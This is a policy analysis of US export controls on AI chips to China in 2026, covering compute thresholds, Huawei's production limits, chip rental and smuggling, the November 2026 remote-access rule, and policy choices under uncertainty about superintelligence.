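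An outside test suggests that current models are some way from doing all of AI research by themselves. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results on five tasks that require a model to do language-model research and development on its own. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in September with 35 percent, against 32 percent for the previous leader, Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.2 has since shown how much work a model can do with enough compute. According to Hindustan Times, an Anthropic engineer asked it to design a prototype operating system, and it coordinated more than 1,000 copies and helpers for eight days to produce one that runs on a laptop. However, writing an operating system is a well-understood task, while much of AI research is deciding what to try.

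Cunningham and colleagues (2026) concluded in September that better AI was not yet speeding up AI research enough for progress to feed on itself. Scores on Epoch AI's index are consistent with that so far. If AI were already speeding up research a great deal, scores should be climbing above the trend they have followed since 2024. That trend gave an expected score of 165.3 for early September, with a 90 percent range of 162 to 171, and Astra's 167 was well within that range. For early December the trend gives 168.8, with a range of 165 to 175. A model that scored well above 175 would be the first clear sign in this series of another change of pace.

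AI could be helping research even if progress follows a straight line. Research may be getting harder as the easy improvements run out, and growing help from AI could be just enough to keep the pace constant. Past scores also can't rule out a threshold that no country has reached, because the predictions in the table above show little visible effect until AI does most of the research work.

As of December 2026, the evidence on research favours smooth returns over the period observed, and it gives governments no reason to think that a lead of a few months has begun to widen by itself. The rise from less than 1 percent to 26 percent in half a year is still the strongest reason to take the argument for denial seriously, because a share growing that fast could pass 50 percent before a new chip control had much effect.

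## How soon controls act, and whether they speed up Chinese chipmaking

A ban on chip sales leaves the chips already in China running, so Chinese companies fall behind only gradually, as they miss out on chips they would have bought. If a single date will decide the contest, a control has to start early enough before it for that shortfall to build up. A control can also start too early, because refusing to sell chips gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to make their own.

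### From a new rule to a weaker model

If a country makes no chips and imports would have doubled its compute every year, then six months after a complete ban it has 71 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. It has half after one year and a quarter after two.

The effect on the country's models comes later still. Installing a large shipment of chips takes months, and developers need several more months to train and test a model. A model released nine months after a ban may therefore have used only chips that arrived before the ban. With these delays, a chip control takes roughly one to two years to noticeably weaken a country's models. Stockpiling an extra year's worth of chips postpones the whole effect by about a year.

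Equipment controls take longer to have an effect because factories keep the machines they already have. The effort to keep EUV machines out of China, which began in 2018, had little effect on SMIC at first because its 14-nanometre process didn't need them. By 2026, according to Epoch AI, Huawei was stuck on 5-to-7-nanometre-class processes. Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking circuits vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first AI chip to use it isn't due until 2030.

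The December 2024 ban on high-bandwidth memory seems to have taken about a year to affect production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the more advanced 910C. CNAS cited lower forecasts for 2026, of 300,000 to 600,000 910Cs. This is probably because Huawei used up memory it had bought before the ban.

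| Control | What keeps working afterwards | Rough time before Chinese models suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Nothing, once the operator cuts off the customer | Months |
| Chip sales | Installed and stockpiled chips | One to two years |
| Chipmaking equipment | Installed machines, and the chips they make | Three years or more |

These delays matter most if returns have a threshold. If an official in December 2026 expects a decisive capability in early 2028, a new chip control could still do some good, but a new equipment control would come too late.

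### When controls could backfire

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. With open sales, China starts with 4 units of compute, and its compute doubles every year. With controls, it starts with only 1 unit, but the controls spur its own chipmakers so much that its compute triples every year.

| Years from the start | Chinese compute with open sales | Chinese compute with controls |
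|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 32 | 27 |
| 4 | 64 | 81 |
| 5 | 128 | 243 |

The two totals are equal when 4 × 2^t = 3^t, which gives

t = ln 4 / ln 1.5 = 3.4 years

Controls reduce Chinese compute for the first 3.4 years and raise it afterwards. If one date is decisive, controls help only if it falls within that period. Even then, the delay may be short. China would reach 10 units of compute nine months later than with open sales, but 20 units only five months later.

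Controls remain worthwhile for longer if returns are smooth, because the lead counts in every year. Controls initially add 1.39k to the American advantage, and that gain shrinks by 0.41k a year. It eventually becomes a loss, but the accumulated losses cancel the earlier gains only 6.8 years after controls begin. Over five years, someone who believes in smooth returns would therefore still choose controls, while someone who expects a decisive capability in the fifth year would choose open sales.

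The result depends on how much of China's growth the controls cause. In the example, the controls raise yearly growth from twofold to threefold, so they account for 37 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale (ln 1.5 / ln 3). The next table keeps growth under controls at threefold and varies that share.

| Share of growth that controls cause | Yearly growth with open sales | Years until controls raise Chinese compute |
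|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7-fold | 2.5 |
| 37% | 2-fold | 3.4 |
| 20% | 2.4-fold | 6.3 |
| 10% | 2.7-fold | 12.6 |
| None | 3-fold | Never |

Fast growth in Chinese chipmaking is not enough to show that controls have backfired. A small industry can triple its output more easily than a large one, and China's might have grown nearly as fast without controls.

### Whether October 2022 was too early

If the example had begun with the first controls in October 2022, they would have started to raise Chinese compute in March 2026. Someone who expects a decisive capability around 2030 could conclude that Washington acted too soon, because the controls slowed China while models were still fairly weak and gave Chinese companies eight years to prepare. On this view, the United States should have kept selling chips, let China depend on them, and cut off supplies shortly before the threshold.

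The case for waiting is strongest if China has no chip industry when sales stop. In the example, if Washington cut off sales after two years, China would stay at 16 units, whereas under early controls it would reach 27 units after three years and 81 after four. But this assumes that open sales would have kept Chinese chipmaking weak, and Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022. It also discouraged companies from buying the H20 and H200 when Washington allowed their sale. If China kept building factories while it imported chips, it would have both the factories and the imported chips after a late cut-off.

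If they waited, officials would also have to recognise a decisive capability one to two years before it arrived, and act before Chinese buyers saw the same signs and stockpiled. Those who defend the 2022 date can say that an early control protects against getting this timing wrong. The downside of acting early depends on how much the controls really speed up Chinese production.

A broader objection is that policies on chip production hardly matter, whenever they start. If AI takes over research and transforms the balance of power within a year or two, new factories and equipment controls will come too late to affect the outcome. If the change takes decades, China can build its own chip industry in that time, and being a few years behind in chips won't determine the balance of power.

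But a fast transition need not begin soon. If it began in 2032 and lasted a year, each country would enter it with chips from factories equipped in the late 2020s. The EUV restriction shows that a decision can affect chip supply eight years later. Chip policy can also matter in a gradual transition, because under smooth returns a higher compute ratio brings some benefit every year. The objection is strongest if a fast transition begins within about two years. New equipment controls would then be useless, although those from 2018 to 2024 would still limit China's chip supply.

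### What limits Chinese production

If each 910C counts as two of the older 910Bs, SemiAnalysis's figures imply that Huawei's output of compute grew 1.9- to 2.9-fold in 2025. Some of that growth depended on foreign parts, including the TSMC silicon, so it overstates what Chinese factories could do alone.

Many of the chips those factories make are defective. In 2025 Epoch AI cited reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's. If a wafer cost the same at both companies, each working chip would cost SMIC nearly twice as much. SMIC also used little of its capacity for Ascend chips because, according to SemiAnalysis, smaller phone processors were more profitable. SMIC could quickly shift capacity to AI chips if they became more profitable or the government demanded more of them.

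Memory is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two gaps puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 percent in 2028. The analysis that Anthropic cites puts the 2026 figure higher, at 4 percent, perhaps because it includes chips made with stockpiled foreign memory.

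Even to double its share, Huawei would have to increase its output of compute about 3.5-fold a year if Nvidia's keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. Memory is also where the controls could most plausibly backfire, because the 2024 ban gave Chinese memory makers a large customer, Huawei, that can't buy elsewhere. Nobody has estimated how much of their expansion would have happened without the ban.

Huawei already has more customers for its processors than it can serve. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company lacked the capacity "to even satisfy the demand in China" (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). So for now, blocking Nvidia's sales can only encourage Huawei and its suppliers to invest in capacity for later years.

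Huawei's designs are improving faster than planned. *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the 960DT chip should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. Tom's Hardware lists its speed as 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, about the same as Nvidia's H200 without sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the H200's listed speed. Huawei may therefore soon match a chip that Nvidia launched in 2023. But finishing the design early doesn't give Huawei the memory or factory capacity to make the chip in large numbers.

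### What satellites show at Horinger

Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger helps check production estimates without relying only on company statements. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, then worked out how much heat they could remove to estimate the site's electrical power. Epoch compared the result, 286 megawatts for four buildings, with the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). It then used Huawei's sales, allowing for the time between sale and installation, to estimate which chips were inside.

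Three of the four buildings at Huawei's Horinger site are running, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910Bs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates their combined compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects 141,000 in early 2028.

China has a larger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with 123,000 H100-equivalents. The largest known American site therefore has about 9 times the computing power of the largest known Chinese one, compared with 14 times that of Horinger. Epoch expects the VNET site to reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027. Since a 910C is worth about three-quarters of an H100, the expansion would need about 350,000 more 910Cs, which exceeds the lower forecast for Huawei's total output in 2026. The projection therefore depends on a large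 rise in Chinese output, or on one customer getting a very large share of it.

Xataka takes the Horinger study as evidence that China lacks chips more than electricity. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing for the same power as the chips in Chinese data centres, so a Chinese data centre needs about 2.5 times the electricity to keep up. Epoch expects the gap between China and the United States to narrow but not close this decade.

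### The extra cost to Chinese companies

The extra electricity is cheap compared with the chips. Horinger's equipment draws 170 megawatts, which would cost about $75 million a year at an assumed price of 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. More efficient chips would save about $45 million of that a year, less than 1 percent of the $6.4 billion that Epoch estimates the site cost to build.

Huawei's chips have not always cost more for the same computing performance. Epoch AI notes that the 910B had about a third of the performance of Nvidia's H100 at about a third of the price. The bigger difficulty is getting the chips to work well together. Developers need Huawei's CANN software to program them, but it is much younger than Nvidia's CUDA, and developers complain of frequent crashes and poor documentation. Many Chinese companies therefore used Huawei chips to run finished models and saved their Nvidia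 chips for training. Of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024, more than 90 percent were trained on Western hardware.

Epoch gives no overall figure for the added cost, but expects it to put China at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. If the added cost were 50 percent per unit of compute, a company with a fixed budget would get a third less compute. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that would set the company back by less than two months. The setback could be far greater if the company couldn't get enough chips at any price.

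### Smuggled and rented chips

The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that almost half of China's AI compute came from chips that its companies rent abroad (24 percent) or smuggle in (22 percent), according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried in Mint. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* adds that the institute thought rental could reach about a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's April figures imply that rental had already passed a third, at 36 percent, with smuggling at 16 percent.

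Chip rental grew out of an ambiguity in the rules. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security barred chip exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the Bureau didn't say whether this covered a Chinese company that rented the chips without receiving them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers of American AI chips, and Malaysia became the largest centre for Chinese customers.

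These routes weakened the controls, but they probably also reduced any boost the controls gave to Chinese chipmaking, since a company that can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less need to switch to Huawei. Closing these routes takes compute away from China but also strengthens the market for Chinese chips.

Smuggling is hard to police with few inspectors. Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, and one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia. That December, an officer visited a warehouse in the region to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company had already shipped its real servers, which cost $510 million or more, to China, and it showed the officer dummies with stickers peeled from the originals. Mint reports that the number of officers should reach 20 by the end of 2026 and could grow to 65 a year later if Congress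 funds them.

### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order that changed the official term.

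| Part of the rule | What needs a licence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Advanced chips for a data centre anywhere that gives covered companies more than 12 million TPP | Commercial recommender systems |
| Five countries | Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Companies with a US headquarters or US parent, subject to reporting |

The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company therefore can't escape the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary. It also can't escape by renting through an intermediary, and Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* says this includes one that trains a model on the company's behalf.

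The licence requirement applies when an exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will serve this purpose. To show they lacked that knowledge, exporters need records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. National Law Review explains that if an operator can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping.

For operators that were already providing this much compute, the 90-day period to obtain a licence ends on 17 February 2027. Officials will review applications case by case. The exemption for recommender systems excludes any system that generates new content or contains a model that can. The exemption could be hard to apply to Alibaba and ByteDance, which run shopping and video services and also develop advanced models.

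The Bureau chose the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), most shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless they involve only preapproved entities.

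Foreign factories have to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule leaves them fewer ways to do so when the designer is based in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in places such as Israel that don't already have approved status. The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, including its control on model weights.

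The Bureau calls the remote-access control "a logical extension of existing controls", but it claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited large-scale rental to Chinese companies. National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban had existed for three years without the industry noticing. Morrison Foerster says the Bureau's claims about past deals are open to dispute. If the Bureau is right, companies that rented out chips before November may have broken the law. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

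### How much the rule could change

A remote-access control can take effect much faster than a chip ban because an operator can cut off a customer's access to chips that are already running. If rented compute made up 24 percent of China's total and China lost all of it, the American lead would grow by about 1.2 months, assuming effective compute grows 15-fold a year. With ChinaTalk's figure of 36 percent, the lead would grow by about two months. Mint's report that Washington has taken "the upper hand" seems too strong given these figures. But rented chips are often newer than those in China and already connected in large clusters, so losing them could hurt China's biggest training runs more than the drop in total compute suggests.

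American companies may also rent the chips that Chinese customers leave behind. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 percent of its customers by mid-2027. Other operators may smuggle their chips into China instead. Smuggling would leave Washington with less control than before, because American officials can inspect a rented chip in Malaysia and its operator can switch it off.

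Damac, a Dubai data-centre operator that serves Alibaba, reacted the day after the rule took effect by giving up its deposit on a $49 million land deal in Malaysia. How many other companies follow will depend on enforcement. President Trump recently helped Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive, 11 days after his departure, despite questions from lawmakers in both parties about sales to China.

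### Tencent and Alibaba respond

Tencent's executives said the rule would hurt training more than the running of finished models. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected no effect on the cloud business, which could run models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). But Martin Lau, Tencent's president, admitted the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. He also predicted the restrictions would "speed up" the Chinese chip industry, because every Chinese company would have to rely on it.

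Lau's prediction supports the idea that controls backfire but doesn't show by how much. Tencent's capital spending had already risen more than sixfold in a year, to $12.2 billion in the quarter before the rule, so the rule can't explain that increase.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect products and services in 2027 and could slow cloud revenue growth to between 30 and 45 percent, with growth recovering to 50 percent or more by 2028. He expected T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, to increase production in 2027 or 2028, and said its current chips could train very large models.

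If Wu is right, the rule will do most of its damage within about two years. That would still help the United States if a decisive capability arrived in 2027, but much less if it arrived in 2030. Wu had reason to reassure investors, though, especially because Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange. T-Head will probably also have to compete with Huawei for China's scarce memory and advanced manufacturing capacity, so both companies may expand more slowly than they hope.

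## Choosing a policy when the shape of returns is unknown

American officials have to approve or refuse chip exports without knowing whether a decisive threshold exists or how much compute it would take to reach it. Any doubling of Chinese compute might therefore be the one that reaches it, which is also an argument for seeking the largest possible lead.

### A threshold that could be anywhere

Suppose the threshold lies between a and b units of compute, and each doubling in that range is equally likely to contain it. If a country has C units, and C is between a and b, the chance that it has reached the threshold is

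P = ln(C / a) / ln(b / a)

If the decisive capability is worth V, the country's expected advantage is V × P. This advantage rises by the same amount with every doubling of C, as in the smooth formula, k × ln C. Here k equals V / ln(b / a), so each doubling adds less when the range is wider.

The next table applies this to the chip sales that raise China's compute from 1 unit to 3 while the United States has 10.

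| Where the threshold could lie | China's chance with 1 unit | China's chance with 3 units | Chance that only the US has reached it, before the sales | The same, after the sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 50 | 15% | 39% | 50% | 26% |
| 2 to 4 | 0% | 58% | 100% | 42% |
| 5 to 50 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

The sales add about 24 percentage points to China's chance if the range is 0.5 to 50, 58 points if it is 2 to 4, and nothing if it is 5 to 50.

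An official who knew the threshold was between 2 and 4 units could safely sell China one unit and refuse the second, which would do all the damage. If the official knew only that it was between 0.5 and 50, the first unit would do more harm, adding 15 percentage points to the chance that China crosses the threshold, compared with 9 for the second. Targeting therefore helps only if officials have good evidence of where the threshold lies, and public estimates are much too vague for that. For example, Amodei's "millions of chips", read as anything from 1 million to 10 million, covers more than three doublings.

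Even good evidence that China can't reach the threshold would soon go out of date as algorithms improve. If the compute needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, the sales in the last row would begin to matter after about six months, and after a year they would give China a 26 percent chance of reaching the threshold instead of none.

These results depend on giving each doubling of compute equal odds of containing the threshold. If each unit of compute between 0.5 and 50 had equal odds instead, the threshold would probably be far above anything China has, and the sales would add only 4 points. Equal odds for each doubling make more sense for someone who doesn't know whether the threshold is thousands of chips or millions. An official who thinks there is only an even chance that any threshold exists would halve the estimated effect of the sales, from 24 points to 12. That official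 would give up less to prevent the sales, but would still find no particular level of Chinese compute at which to set a limit.

In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, expect very different things from AI but share a worry about selling H200 chips to China. Chris McGuire thought an "AI takeoff" might be starting and warned that the sales could advance China's computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. Michael Horowitz considers superintelligence unlikely and compares AI to electricity, but he bet that the sales would do more to help China compete at the frontier than to weaken its incentive to invest in its own AI companies.

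### Eight possible worlds

The shape of returns is only one of the things officials don't know. In their January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sullivan and Feldman combine their three questions into eight possible worlds. In the worlds where AI falls short of superintelligence, they call it "bounded and jagged", meaning it hits limits and remains much better at some tasks than others. In the worlds where China isn't racing, it concentrates on using and copying what others build.

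| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Advice on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten them as far as officials can enforce, throughout the chip supply chain |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | None specific; protect model weights, compute and key talent |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Essentially useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they buy time |
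| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | None; use a brief lead to strengthen defences or to block others |
| 5 | Limited | Hard | Racing | Keep them to slow China, without hindering the use of American AI abroad |
| 6 | Limited | Hard | Not racing | None; share AI with partners but keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | Limited | Easy | Racing | Expect less benefit; in extreme cases they could hold back the spread of American AI |
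| 8 | Limited | Easy | Not racing | None; make American and allied systems the world's default |

Sullivan and Feldman discuss chip controls only for the worlds in which China is racing. Officials can't assume that the four worlds in which it isn't racing would last, because China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. It could also race in secret.

Spending figures don't show whether China is racing now. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. But he attributes Chinese developers' shortage of compute to export controls as well as limited capital, so China might spend this little even if it wanted to race.

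The essay marks a change for Sullivan, who in 2022 called for as large a lead as possible without making that goal depend on how AI developed. But he still opposes selling more chips. A few months after the essay, he wrote in *The Tech High Ground* that relaxing the controls amounts to "voluntarily surrendering one of the most decisive advantages" that the United States and its allies have. The two positions are compatible if he thinks China still finds it hard to catch up, or at least can't yet make enough good chips.

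Segal, also at CFR, likewise thinks AI's effect on world politics depends on how the technology develops, but he gives no advice on export controls. He is more concerned with who will hold power. If AI learns to improve itself and still needs enormous amounts of compute, countries outside the leading two may never catch up. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could also come to rival governments in some respects. They understand their models better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could surprise even their own government. An official who planned to tighten controls once superintelligence looked close would therefore depend on warnings from these companies, some of which have a commercial interest in whether it is judged to be close.

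### Why ease of catching up matters as much

Worlds 1 and 3 differ only in how easily China can catch up, yet Sullivan and Feldman recommend the strictest possible controls in World 1 and say controls might be useless in World 3. The reason, according to AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, is that a country can dominate through AI only if it makes a breakthrough it can defend.

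In a rough calculation with a threshold between 0.5 and 50, the chip sales reduce the chance that only the United States has the decisive capability from 50 to 26 percent. The resulting loss of lead time depends on how quickly China could otherwise match the capability. The United States loses an average of 2.9 months as the only country with it if China would need 12 months, and 0.7 months if China would need three.

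Chip controls keep some value in World 3 if China catches up through distillation, theft or published methods instead of its own chips. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes China as having a "large and growing deficit in computing power" and trying to make up for it partly with smuggled and rented chips. Stricter enforcement can reduce both smuggling and renting.

China does not yet have a large enough alternative supply of chips. David Feith, testifying to Congress in June 2026, cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 or 2 percent as much advanced AI compute as the United States that year. World 3 with good Chinese chips, where controls achieve nothing, is therefore still some way off.

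The choice of policy affects which world officials are in, so they can't find that out first and then choose. Sullivan and Feldman point out that looser controls make catching up easier, and that Beijing will decide whether to race based partly on how hard it thinks catching up would be. If Washington sold chips because Chinese companies were catching up anyway, the sales would help them catch up faster.

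### What officials can undo

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to start from the world they think most likely and choose policies that suit it. Officials should then ask which of those policies would do serious damage if they had guessed wrong, and which they could reverse.

American officials can't recall chips already in China, and how long a mistaken sale matters depends on the returns to compute. Suppose that, apart from the sale, both countries' compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Under smooth returns, about half the damage to the American advantage is gone after one year and three-quarters after two, because the chips sold become a smaller part of China's total. But if the advantage depends on reaching a threshold, the chips become more useful over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach it.

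Rented chips are easier to take back. According to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, some operators in Southeast Asia wrote contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American export rules changed. A customer that was cut off would keep any model it had already trained but lose access to the chips it was using to run that model or train the next one.

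Officials who wanted to keep their options open would let Chinese companies rent chips before letting them buy any. Rental has its own dangers, but it is the form of access that Washington can most easily end. In 2026, Washington instead approved nearly 900,000 chips for sale to Chinese companies by May, then restricted large-scale rental in November.

A government can lift a ban in a day, but Chinese factories built in response to it will keep running. Former customers may not return either. For example, Beijing restricted purchases of H200s even after Washington had licensed them.

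Beijing might have done the same without any American ban. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China's leaders are determined to build a chip industry "one way or another", and that American chips would only give the country "a big boost" in the years this takes (quoted in The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). If he is right, the ban didn't cause the loss of the Chinese market, and lifting it won't win the market back. Nobody knows how much Chinese investment the controls have caused, though officials can count the chips they regret selling.

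### The four policies across the worlds

The table applies Sullivan and Feldman's test to the four policies.

| Policy | Works best in | Does most harm in | What officials can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible lead | Worlds 1 and 5, and World 3 while China lacks good chips | World 7 | Any Chinese factories and lost customers it causes |
| Denial before a decisive threshold | World 1, with good evidence about the threshold | World 1, if officials act too late | Chips sold before the controls begin |
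| Wider sales | Worlds 7 and 8 | World 1 | Every chip sold |
| Fixed compute ratio | World 5 | World 1, because China's allowance keeps growing | Chips sold before officials tighten the ratio |

Seeking the largest possible lead works in more scenarios than the other policies, though it is also the most likely to provoke retaliation. Wider sales do the most harm where the stakes are highest, and that harm is the hardest to reverse. A fixed ratio is a reasonable compromise if superintelligence does not arrive, but officials would have to abandon it as a threshold approached. Denial could have fewer drawbacks than seeking the largest possible lead, but only if officials had much better evidence about the threshold than anyone has published.

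Equipment controls do well in this test whichever policy officials choose for chips. By slowing Chinese chipmaking, they help prevent the version of World 3 in which chip controls are useless. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that these controls were crucial to keeping the American lead, and that the lead "is not irreversible". Equipment controls take three years or more to affect Chinese models, so officials have to decide on them long before knowing which world they are in. Limits on remote access work within months, so officials can wait for more evidence before changing them.

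Even the best-known advocate of wider sales accepts some limit. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) argued that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. A compute ratio barely above 1:1 could satisfy the second condition, so his principle permits far larger sales than Phillips-Robins and Tan would allow. Under it, though, the government would still protect a US lead in the quantity of chips.

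### Signs that should change the policy

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to keep updating the odds of each world, and the government to have a plan ready for all eight. A score far above the trend in Epoch AI's index, or evidence that AI had begun to speed up research substantially, would make World 1 or World 3 more likely. A long run of scores below the trend would strengthen the case for chip sales.

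The November rule on remote access could show how much Chinese developers depend on American chips to keep up. If Chinese models fall further behind in late 2027 or 2028, renting those chips had probably been helping, and further limits on compute would probably widen the American lead. If the gap stays near its present six or seven months, distillation and better methods would look more important. Officials would have to allow for smuggling and new Chinese chips, since either could hide the rule's effect.

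A third sign is how many chips China makes. If Huawei's output rose from a few percent of Nvidia's to a quarter, blocking American chip sales would hold China back much less. That would weaken the case for chip controls even if superintelligence were close.

These signs will be hard to read. Segal, in the collection by McGuire and colleagues, warns that Chinese chipmakers may exaggerate or understate their progress, and that AI's spread through an economy is harder to measure than a new model's abilities. ChinaTalk concludes that without a credible count of China's compute, judgements about the controls can rest only on "hunches".

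Congress could help officials count smuggled chips by passing the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks and reports of diverted chips. Reuters reports that lawmakers may add the act to the annual defence bill they expect to pass in December 2026. But the checks wouldn't show what anyone was using the chips for.

### Planning for the worst case

Critics can object that planning for the worst case will always favour tighter controls. Suppose refusing a year of sales costs American companies $10 billion, a little more than Nvidia's recent licensed sales to China would bring in. If the sales have a one in ten chance of giving China a decisive capability it would otherwise miss, refusing them is worthwhile whenever the harm would exceed $100 billion. At a chance of one in a thousand, the harm would have to exceed $10 trillion. Someone who fears a permanent loss of power to China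 can easily imagine harm that large, so the odds hardly affect the decision.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a related criticism of the thinking behind the 2022 controls. Officials feared that China would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". If nobody specifies the advantages, officials can assume any amount of harm from them.

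One reply is that tighter controls have worst cases of their own. Beijing answered "small yard, high fence" with sweeping export controls, which a CFR article calls a "big square, great wall" policy. Sullivan himself warns that tit-for-tat retaliation over trade restrictions could do more harm than good. Controls could also provoke sabotage, or speed up Chinese chipmaking until Washington could no longer restrict China's supply.

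An official also has to estimate how much a control changes China's chance of crossing the threshold. If the threshold lies between 5 and 50 units, keeping China at 1 unit instead of 3 makes no difference for the first six months, however terrible the outcome of crossing it would be. The $10 billion calculation is valid only if the one-in-ten figure is how much the sales raise China's chance.

This reply removes the automatic preference for tighter controls, but the two kinds of risk still aren't equal. Huawei's output is a few percent of Nvidia's, so China is unlikely to make American chip controls useless within the next two years, whereas a large sale of H200s would add to Chinese compute as soon as the buyers installed them. For now, the worst case therefore favours refusing large sales of advanced chips. It supports extending the controls to more products and countries much less strongly,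 because each step takes less compute from China and gives Beijing and American allies another reason to retaliate or stop cooperating.
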